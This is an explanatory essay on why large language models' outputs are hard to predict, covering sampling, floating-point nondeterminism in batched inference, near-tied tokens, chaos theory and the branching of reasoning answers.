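# Why the Behaviour of Large AI Systems Is Hard to Predict

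## What does it mean to call an AI system chaotic or unpredictable?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, estimating at each step which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on such models, and companies now also use them to write software and do parts of scientific research. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its estimates fit a very large body of text, but they do not write the rules by which the model answers a question. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can look up all of these numbers, but reading them is not enough to predict how the model will answer a new question or to explain why.

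News reports often turn this into a sweeping claim. Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023) said that the builders of AI "often can't predict or explain their systems' behavior". It gave several reasons: one prompt can lead to many different answers, the calculation has a random element and up to trillions of variables, and developers work partly by lore and shared tricks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) went further, calling it an "indisputable truth" that the companies do not know exactly why or how their models work.

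Random answers, failed forecasts and missing explanations are separate matters, and a system can show one without the others. Knowing how a model produces text helps to tell them apart.

### Training and text generation

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple curved function. The output goes to the next layer, which does the same. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise.

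For a language model, the training text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network returns a probability for every token that might follow. The program then looks up the token that did follow and computes the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces: a high probability for the right token gives a low loss. Calculus supplies, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes one such step as

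θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this over and over, usually on small batches of text that it draws at random. Nothing in the procedure mentions grammar or chemistry. Whatever skill the finished model has at either is a by-product of lowering the loss, plus later rounds of training in which developers reward helpful answers.

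Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit z(i), its probability is

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the favourite to 87 per cent, and raising T to 2 drops it to 51.

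The software then picks the next token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, which adds no deliberate randomness. Under random sampling, it draws a token according to the probabilities. Either way, it appends the token to the text and runs the whole network again, so each token becomes part of the input for every later one. Developers add randomness to avoid repetition. Farid notes that greedy or low-temperature text tends to fall into loops, repeating a phrase until the length limit, while very high temperatures make the text incoherent.

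### Chaos in the mathematical sense

In everyday speech chaos is disorder. In mathematics it is the behaviour of a system that follows fixed rules, stays within bounds, and magnifies tiny differences in its starting state until prediction fails. Imagine two copies of a system whose states differ at first by a small amount d(0). The entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the gap after a time t as approximately

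d(t) = d(0)e^(λt).

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. If λ is negative, the states converge. If it is positive, the gap between them grows exponentially until it is as wide as the system allows, and then the formula stops applying.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyses an idealised game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, that stand at least L = 5 cm apart. A second ball travels along a parallel path a tiny distance d to one side. Because the disk is curved, the two balls strike it at points that differ by an angle of at least d/R, measured from the disk's centre. Reflection doubles this angle, so the outgoing paths diverge by at least 2d/R, and the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach the next disk. Since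 2L/R equals 5 for these sizes, every bounce widens the gap at least fivefold.

An initial uncertainty of 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 244 million, over twelve bounces, reaching 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it. In the formula above, λ is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6 per bounce.

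Better equipment helps very little in predicting the ball's path. If the launch is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to the size of a disk after about three bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces. More intelligence wouldn't help either, since the rules are school geometry and already completely known. AI Impacts observes that skilled players keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic.

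For a system to be chaotic, exponential growth is not enough; its paths must also fold back into a limited region, so that they mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of multiplying by 1.1 at every step. The gaps between neighbouring values grow exponentially, but the values themselves grow without limit, and an error of one per cent stays an error of one per cent. Mathematicians and scientists still have not agreed on one exact definition of chaos.

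The mathematical idea of chaos fits language models even more loosely. Farid notes that a prompt passes through a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100, and that the text grows with every token, so an exponent that describes behaviour over an infinite run must be replaced by short-run versions. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, demonstrated chaos in a modified loop but described ordinary text generation as a different system. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found that a small model's answers under greedy decoding separate in jumps rather than along a smooth exponential curve.

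### Five things people mean by "chaotic"

Writers use "chaotic" of AI systems in at least five senses, one of which is mathematical chaos. Simple cases show how independent these senses are.

Deliberate randomness is the easiest source of unpredictability to isolate. If a tiny program prints "heads" or "tails" with equal odds, its author can understand it fully and know its long-run behaviour before running it, but still can't predict the next result. In a language model, this kind of unpredictability comes from sampling, and greedy decoding removes it.

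A system can be chaotic without being random or large. One version of the logistic map has a single variable and no random element. At each step, it replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, the value after nine steps is 0.96, but starting from 0.201, it is 0.45. (The gap shrinks at the sixth step, which is why the Lyapunov exponent has to be an average.) The value after n steps can be calculated without computing the steps in between, because if the starting value is sin²(a), the result is sin²(2ⁿa). But this formula doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because any error in a also doubles at every step.

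People also say "chaotic" when they mean complex, that is, made of very many interacting parts. Journalists who write about "trillions of variables" are describing complexity in this sense. A system with many parts can still be easy to predict. A company's wage spreadsheet may have a million linked cells, but raising every salary by two per cent raises the total by two per cent. The entry *Chaos* (2006) in the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* observes that scientists who call a system chaotic normally imply relatively simple dynamics with few variables, so calling a language model chaotic because it is enormous nearly reverses the scientific usage. The exception is a technical definition that equates complexity with a future nobody can describe in compressed form. Under that definition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chaos* treats complexity and a positive Lyapunov exponent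 as the same thing for classical systems.

People can also predict a system's behaviour without knowing its mechanism. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the models to a tomato plant, which grows when you put a seed in the ground, though how it works is another matter. A gardener can predict very reliably what will come up but can't explain the process well. Plants are complex, but a simple mechanism can be unknown too. Someone who has pressed the button on a sealed box a hundred times, and seen the lamp light up each time, can predict that it will light up again without knowing that the box holds only a battery and a wire.

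In the last sense, a system is unpredictable if people can learn what it will do only by running it. One example is a simple rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, the rule must be applied 111 times to reach 1. Chance and measurement error play no part, because the starting number is exact and every run gives the same result. Yet no one has found a general formula that gives the number of steps without carrying them out.

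Popular and even professional writing often confuses these ideas. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes researcher Sam Bowman as writing that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily lay out the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a model's output. The article then restates this as an inability to predict the output from the input. That does not follow, because something can be predictable even when its inner workings are not understood, as the tomato plant shows. The reverse inference also fails, since the pinball's mechanism is fully understood but no one can predict its thirteenth bounce. MIT Technology Review (2024) questionably links the mystery of the models to their size. One of the oddities it discusses is grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after training seemed to have finished. Researchers first reported that effect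 in small networks on simple arithmetic-like tasks.

A large language model that samples its answers combines several of these properties, which is probably why people use the words interchangeably. But the properties call for different remedies. Changing a setting removes the randomness, and research might reduce our ignorance. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* notes that at one level researchers understand these models perfectly well, as neural networks of a known design. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom the 2023 Axios article quotes as a dissenter, holds that the remaining barriers are cultural and political. But because pinball is chaotic, research would not let a player predict many more bounces.

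### One answer, many answers, averages and research bets

How well we can predict a system also depends on what we want to know about it. *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), by the IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, explains why scientists can project the climate fifty years ahead when they cannot predict the weather a few weeks from now. Slightly different conditions early on can change when a storm arrives or the path it takes, but they leave the region's average temperature and rainfall about the same. The IPCC compares this to predicting the age at which people die. Nobody can tell when a particular man will die, but it is well established that men in industrialised countries live to about 75 on average.

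Forecasting the chance of rain is a middle case between predicting a single storm and predicting the climate. Forecasters run their model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and if rain falls on Washington in 30 per cent of the runs, they announce a 30 per cent chance of rain. They predict a distribution of outcomes rather than one definite outcome. Because such methods exist, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable.

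Predictions about AI also range from specific to general. The most specific concern a single output, such as the exact words of the next answer. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims to prove that no one can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take towards its goals, even if those goals are known. The outcome may still be predictable, just as someone who cannot predict a chess champion's next move may be right to expect the champion to win.

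A forecast can also cover the distribution of answers to one prompt. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a marketing speech. The customer wants the wording to be original, even surprising, and needs to know only whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offence and persuade its audience. For many uses, predicting properties like these is more useful than predicting the text.

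An average over many tasks is even easier to predict, because the lucky and unlucky results largely cancel. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of solving each of 1,000 unrelated tasks. Any single result is hard to predict, but the share of tasks the model solves will fall between about 67 and 73 per cent 95 times in 100. The results cancel this way only if the tasks are unrelated, and a change that pushes all the results in the same direction will also move the average.

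An average success rate can also hide what a user most needs to know, which is when the system is likely to fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 per cent of trips. One system's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger can check the map and decide whether to use it. For two of the others, no simple pattern of that kind is visible, so the passenger can't plan around their failures in the same way.

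Predicting whether a research direction will succeed is different from predicting how an existing system will behave. Success depends on experiments that nobody has run and on how much money and effort people put into them, and each direction plays out only once, so there is little to average over. In weather research, for example, knowing how fast errors grow in the atmosphere did not settle in advance what a new kind of model could do about them. Researchers long held that errors at small scales limit useful day-by-day forecasts to about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges that limit. Adjusting the starting conditions fed to GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, cut its average error at ten days by 86 per cent for forecasts across 2020 and gave skill beyond 30 days. Whether anyone can find such starting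 conditions in real time is still unknown, so the practical limit may yet stand.

With the meanings and the targets apart, the 2023 claim that builders "can't predict or explain" their systems breaks up into questions that experiments and track records can answer:

- With random sampling switched off, how far does a tiny change in the prompt or the arithmetic alter the answer?
- With sampling on, how many substantially different answers does one prompt produce, and at which tokens do they part?
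- If developers train the same network twice from different random starts, do the two models behave alike?
- How closely can developers forecast a larger model's loss, and its scores on particular tasks, before they train it?
- Can anyone derive a model's behaviour from its design, data and training rule without running it?
- How much of a given answer can researchers trace to computations inside the network, and which behaviours have caught them by surprise?
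- How often are experts right about which research ideas will work and which are dead ends?

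## Why can a rounding error or one changed word alter a whole answer?

On most servers, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which removes the deliberate randomness from its output. In an experiment for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times under greedy decoding and collected 1,000 tokens of each answer. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

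All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they named Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 different texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72 versions.

The prompt, the model and the settings stayed the same throughout. What varied was the rounding of numbers inside the computer.

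### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so they round after nearly every addition. The result can therefore depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

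Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that uses seven bits for the digits after the leading 1. The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers grows with their size, from about 0.008 just above 1 to 0.0625 between 8 and 16. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, both orders give the same result.

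### How other users' requests change the sum

Language models run on GPUs, chips with many small processors, or cores, that calculate side by side. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the varying answers in this case do not come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results to a shared total as they go. That had been a common explanation, and Yuan and colleagues give a version of it. But the software that runs a finished language model rarely needs to add numbers in that way, and multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

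The rounding varies because servers process many users' requests together, in batches of different sizes. When a batch is large, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the partial totals. Splitting a sum changes the order in which its numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

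The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no user can see or control. The server would return exactly the same answers if the same set of requests arrived again, but a single user sees the result vary with the traffic. This variation comes from the number of requests and how the server divides up the work, and none of the other users' text leaks into the answer.

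The fix was to rewrite the three operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. For one of them, which splits its list into pieces, this meant setting the length of the pieces instead of the number of pieces. A list of 1,000 entries now always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual software might split it into four pieces of 250 one time and leave it whole another time. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

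Repeatable answers take longer to generate. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had not fully optimised the software. The answers are also guaranteed to repeat only within one design of GPU, because another design may add numbers in a different order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a system that restricts all the arithmetic to one standardised operation. Its developers claim that it produces identical results across GPU designs.

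### Near-ties between tokens

A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest score. Suppose the two leading tokens have exact logits of 10.031 and 10.032. If they were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 49.975 and 50.025 per cent. BF16 cannot represent either logit. The nearest values it has are 10 and 10.0625, and their midpoint is 10.03125, so the lower logit rounds down to 10 and the higher one up to 10.0625. The second token still has the highest score, but the stored gap is more than sixty times the real one.

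Now suppose a different order of addition in earlier layers raises the first logit to 10.0315 and lowers the second to 10.031. They round to 10.0625 and 10, so the software picks the first token. If both logits had been slightly lower, say 10.020 and 10.021, both would have rounded to 10, and the software would have had to break the tie by some arbitrary rule.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a real case of this kind. In one run, a model's probabilities for the next word were 49.75 per cent for "know" and 43.91 per cent for "have". In another run on the same question, they were 46.64 per cent for "know" and 46.65 per cent for "have". In logits, the gap in the first run is 0.125, or only two of the 0.0625 steps in the example above.

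After the first different token, rounding hardly matters any more. The two runs are now continuing different texts, so they can diverge further even without more rounding errors.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models under greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table shows the standard deviation of their accuracy, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

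| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's deviation was about one point. Still, researchers often report a difference of a few points as progress. Answer lengths varied much more, with a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens per problem for the two reasoning models on AIME'24.

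Reasoning models are more vulnerable to these small changes partly because they write more, and every extra token is another chance of a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues also found that the gap in probability between the top two tokens is often very small in these models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that the outputs of the reasoning models it tested diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

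### What happens to a tiny difference inside the network

A network begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can change these numbers by far less than any change of wording would, then see how the change affects later layers. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with Llama-3.1-8B on 200 prompts and with the larger GPT-OSS-20B on 20. Half of the prompts tested general knowledge and half were harmful requests. The researchers changed the embeddings in a long series of tiny steps and, after each step, divided the change in the network's final internal state by the size of the step.

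For both models and both kinds of prompt, the median result was exactly zero, while the averages ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps had no effect because rounding erased them, but a few pushed some number over a rounding boundary and made the final state jump. The averages are so large mainly because the researchers divided each jump by a tiny step. The largest drift over a whole series was between 0.0001 and 0.015. The top token's lead over the runner-up also barely changed. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt type, its minimum and average were the same to four decimal places. So on ordinary prompts like these, the jumps posed little risk of changing the next token.

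Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the size of the change to the input. Below a threshold that varies with the input, rounding erases the change and the output stays identical to the last bit. In the chaotic regime above that threshold, rounding errors outweigh the change. In the signal-dominated regime, where changes are larger still, the output follows the actual change in the input. More precise number formats moved the boundaries between regimes to smaller changes but did not eliminate them.

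Close to a tie, though, small changes to the input can switch the winning token. The researchers started from the prompt "The capital of France is", adjusted its embedding until the top two tokens had nearly equal logits, and then varied it in two directions over a grid of about 200 by 200 points. Depending on the directions, between 15.4 and 16.3 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points had different winning tokens. The figure would be about 0.25 per cent if a single straight border crossed the grid, and 50 per cent if a coin toss decided the winner at each point. The regions won by each token were split into roughly 800 fragments.

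The winner of a near-tie therefore depends on rounding, and nobody could predict it without doing the arithmetic. But the researchers built this tie on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how often ties occur in ordinary text. Islam and colleagues also blame numerical errors for failure rates of 23 to 31 per cent in systems of cooperating AI agents, but they did not test any such system.

Jaca and colleagues studied whole answers instead of single tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to a prompt's embedding, had the model answer using greedy decoding, and compared that answer with those produced by slightly different noise. The noise had to be large enough to distinguish from the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic but too small to change the answer's first token.

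In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two answers began with identical words. While the words matched, the difference existed only in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the layers compute for each token, and it sometimes shrank. Then, at some token, the difference was enough to change which token the model chose, and the answers quickly became as different as two answers to that prompt normally are. The Feynman answers fit this pattern, matching for 102 tokens and then differing on a place name.

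A difference in the prompt can reach a later token only through attention, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Jaca and colleagues tested its role by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to:

- With a window of one token, nothing could pass from one position to the next, and the answers never parted.
- With very small windows, the answers parted almost at once, because the altered prompt dominated what the model could see.
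- With medium windows, they stayed together for good. Once identical new tokens had filled the window, the altered prompt was out of reach.
- With large windows, the prompt remained in view and the answers parted again, but later.

The researchers also measured what each part of the network does to a small difference. Attention and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, can both enlarge it in every layer. Outside the first few layers, the feed-forward blocks also enlarge differences on average. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard size, shrinks them again. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, which carries the difference forward. A difference grew quickly in the first few layers, held steady through the middle and shrank towards the end. Doubling the original noise roughly doubled the difference in the middle layers, so a single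 pass through the network responded quite smoothly. The software must then pick one token or another, which turns this smooth response into a jump.

### Is this chaos in the strict sense?

Greedy text generation follows fixed rules once the arithmetic is repeatable, and normalisation keeps the hidden states within bounds. A model with a limited window must eventually repeat itself, because a computer has a finite number of states, but this is weak evidence against chaos since the same is true of every computer simulation of the weather. It is less clear whether tiny differences grow exponentially.

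Answers diverge in jumps because the choice of each token is all-or-nothing, so Jaca and colleagues generally got poor fits when they fitted exponential curves to the distance between answers. They acknowledge that this prevents a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and they instead count the tokens before the answers first differ. As further evidence of chaos, they report that plots of when the hidden states return close to earlier values look somewhat like those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and that the states in the last layer seem to occupy a fractal-like region. These signs are suggestive, but the estimated dimension of that region depends on how one measures distance, and some of the repeating patterns in the plots came from numbered lists in the text. All the results on whole answers come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current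 standards. The researchers repeated only the layer-by-layer measurements on a second model, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The results for FP32 are, I think, harder to square with exponential growth than the poor fits.

Near-ties between tokens explain the benefit of finer rounding better than steadily growing differences do. If an answer changes only when the gap between two tokens is smaller than the rounding error, finer rounding makes changes rarer instead of just postponing them. FP32 is about 65,000 times finer than BF16. If differences multiplied by five at every token, as they do at every bounce in the pinball example, that extra precision would delay the point where answers diverge by only seven tokens. If they grew by 10 per cent per token, the delay would still be fewer than 120 tokens. But on AIME'24, where answers can run to thousands of tokens, each of the four models gave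 FP32 answers of the same length on all 12 set-ups. A few very close ties remain under FP32, and on MATH500 three of the four models still showed small differences in length.

The strongest evidence for exponential growth comes from a different kind of network, which applies the same attention layer to its hidden state again and again without choosing tokens in between. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025), the most accurate of these models, which solved Sudoku puzzles, had slightly positive Lyapunov exponents of about 0.1 per pass. A 96-million-parameter version trained on text had an exponent of 0.196. When the researchers added a little noise to one model's state and ran it for thousands of passes, the difference from the undisturbed run grew exponentially.

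An exponent of 0.1 is weak chaos at most. At that rate, a difference grows fivefold in 16 passes, the number used in the models' training. The pinball's difference grows that much in one bounce. Tomihari and Karakida estimated the exponents over 16 passes on a single random example, and their networks lack several parts of an ordinary language model. They showed that attention can produce mild chaos when it runs in a loop, much as theorists have found chaos in some untrained networks, but they did not show that a chatbot's text is chaotic.

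On present evidence, greedy text generation is very sensitive to small differences at certain tokens, but nobody has shown that it is chaotic in the strict sense. It resembles a long series of votes, most of them landslides. A miscounted ballot changes nothing until a vote is nearly tied, and then the new winner sets a different agenda for every vote that follows. (Random sampling adds branch points of its own, because the draw can take either path even when the arithmetic is exact.)

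### Changing the words of the prompt

Editing a prompt disturbs a model far more than rounding does. Even the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token, along with its embedding. In Islam and colleagues' terms, the model is then responding to signal rather than noise. Users often want this sensitivity, since a single "not" should reverse an answer, but it becomes a problem when an edit doesn't change the meaning.

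Sclar and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They varied only the formatting of test questions, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and found that this could change the accuracy of open models of the time by tens of percentage points. Some of a change that large may come from how the answers are marked. A program that accepts only the letter "B" will mark "the second option" wrong, even though both refer to the same choice.

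Two more recent figures do not measure how often a harmless rewording changes a current model's answer. Islam and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues for the finding that "minor prompt perturbations" turned 13.78 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones. Elsewhere they attribute the same figure to changes of persona, and the 2024 paper's title confirms that it concerns role-playing prompts. Telling a model to answer as a particular character is more than a minor edit. They also cite a 2025 paper by Vijayaraj, in which shifts of about 0.001 in the embeddings changed the diagnosis in 12.4 per cent of clinical cases, but a user could not produce such a shift by typing.

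A server that always adds numbers in the same order will return the same answer to the same prompt 1,000 times, but rephrasing the question may produce a different answer that is just as repeatable. To find out whether an answer depends on the wording, a user has to ask the question in several different ways.

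## How many different answers can a model give, and where do they part ways?

When software samples each token at random, one prompt can lead to an enormous number of different texts. These texts form a tree in which the prompt is the trunk, each possible next token starts a branch, and each branch divides again at the following token. A finished answer is one path from the trunk to a twig.

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) used an early form of this picture, describing models such as GPT-3 as "multiverse generators". A writer known as janus gave a blog post nearly the same name. According to *Link to language models are multiverse generators*, the post playfully compares a model to the physical laws that drive a branching quantum multiverse and introduces Loom, a tool for exploring a model's branches.

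The comparison fits the texts well, since two paths that differ in one token can never lead to the same text. But they can still reach the same conclusion, so a model that can write a vast number of texts may give very few different answers.

### Counting the branches

The entropy of a token measures how uncertain the choice is before the software makes it. If token i has probability p(i), the entropy is

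H = −Σ p(i) log p(i),

with natural logarithms and a sum that runs over the whole vocabulary. H is zero when one token is certain. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of choices, which is how many equally likely tokens would produce the same uncertainty. Two tokens at 50 per cent each give exactly 2. Three tokens at 67, 24 and 9 per cent, as in the temperature example earlier, give about 2.3, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to about 1.6.

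The entropies of successive tokens add up, so the effective numbers of choices multiply. At an average of 1.5 choices per token, 100 tokens give 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17, texts. Reading one per second would take about 13 billion years.

In real text, the number of plausible choices varies greatly from one token to the next. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, wrote while working on competition mathematics problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, equivalent to 1.01 effective choices or fewer. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, equivalent to about two. If 80 tokens in a text of 100 had only one option and the other 20 each had two equally likely options, the number of possible texts would drop to 2^20, about a million.

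Twenty choices between two words can produce about a million different texts, but if every choice is between "so" and "therefore", all the texts mean the same thing. If the question is multiple choice with four options, the effective number of answers can't exceed four, however long the model writes. Researchers have to follow the branches to the end to learn how many conclusions they reach and where they separate.

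### Looking for the tokens that change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question. At each token position in that answer, they inserted each of the most probable tokens (up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent) and had the model finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. They weighted these answers by the probability of the paths that led to them to estimate how likely each final answer still was at each position in the original text. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where those likelihoods suddenly jumped.

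In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The 34th token was "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in 1967. Almost all continuations from there ended in the wrong answer, whereas replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to a completely different set of outcomes.

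Some branch points look much less important than a name. In a word problem about electricity use, the likeliest final answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket to add a detail it didn't need. (Both were wrong. The answer was 21.)

The method uses about a million tokens for every question, so Bigelow and colleagues tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of questions with at least one sudden jump varied widely:

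| Task | Questions with a jump |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% |
| Mathematics problems with free answers | 27% |
| Short stories with two permitted endings | 7% |
| Coin-flip puzzles | 0% |

Where the test found no jump, the model mostly leaned towards a single outcome from the first token to the last.

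Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a sampled text would reach its end without taking any alternative token that greatly shifts the outcome. The averages ranged from 13 to 33 per cent depending on the task, which would mean that most texts fork somewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the coin-flip puzzles, where the estimate was only 20 per cent even though none of them had a jump. One test detects sudden changes along the original text, while the other adds up many unlikely detours. Still, if four runs in five really shifted towards other outcomes, the model could hardly have favoured one answer so steadily. The jumps are safer evidence. They show that branch points exist and that many questions have none, though only for one model that is now several generations old.

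### Which steps of a long argument decide the answer?

Reasoning models write long texts, so they have more places to branch but also more chances to notice a mistake. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest average entropy were words that link one step to the next, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because". The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions.

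High entropy alone doesn't make a token a branch point, because two equally likely words may lead to the same answer. So the researchers changed the temperature separately for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and for the rest. Lowering it on the high-entropy tokens hurt the model's mathematics scores more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it on those tokens gave much better results than raising it on the rest, which could turn the text into nonsense. The model evidently does better with some randomness where an argument can change direction and very little within each step.

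Experiments on training found a similar pattern. In one common method, a program checks the model's final answers and the training rewards correct ones. Wang and colleagues restricted the resulting changes to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. A model with 32 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) then scored 7.71 points higher on AIME'24 than when training used every token, a difference of a little over two problems. For the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, the restriction made little difference. Training on only the other four-fifths of tokens made the results markedly worse. These experiments show which tokens matter for learning, which is only indirect evidence about where answers divide.

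In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested directly how individual sentences, rather than tokens, affect a model's final answer. They used 20 solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a replacement. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original and compared the final answers in the two groups.

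Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, changed the final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations appeared to matter most. A calculation may supply the number that the model needs, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation inevitable. Only the test that lets the model rewrite everything from a given sentence onwards measures this effect of the plan.

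One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five digits would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. More careful arithmetic won't correct the answer, so the model has to reconsider its approach.

The study covers only ten problems, chosen from 1,000 because the model solved them between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. It therefore shows where answers diverge on problems the model solves inconsistently, but not how common such problems are. Deleting a sentence once can also mislead if the model brings the idea back a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is to deletion.

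### Many texts, few ideas

On many questions, a model's different continuations reach the same answer. Bogdan and colleagues left out the last part of each solution because, beyond a certain sentence, more than 98 per cent of the continuations ended in the same answer, though their wording could still vary. Developers use such agreement when they sample several answers to a problem and take the most common one.

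Later training narrows the tree of possible continuations further. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the effective number of choices per token, which it calls the branching factor, in two generations of Meta's Llama models, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) summarises the result: before this training, the models begin with many plausible continuations, while afterwards they concentrate their probability on a few from the start. Writing out a chain of reasoning extends this concentration to later positions, so complete answers vary less from sample to sample.

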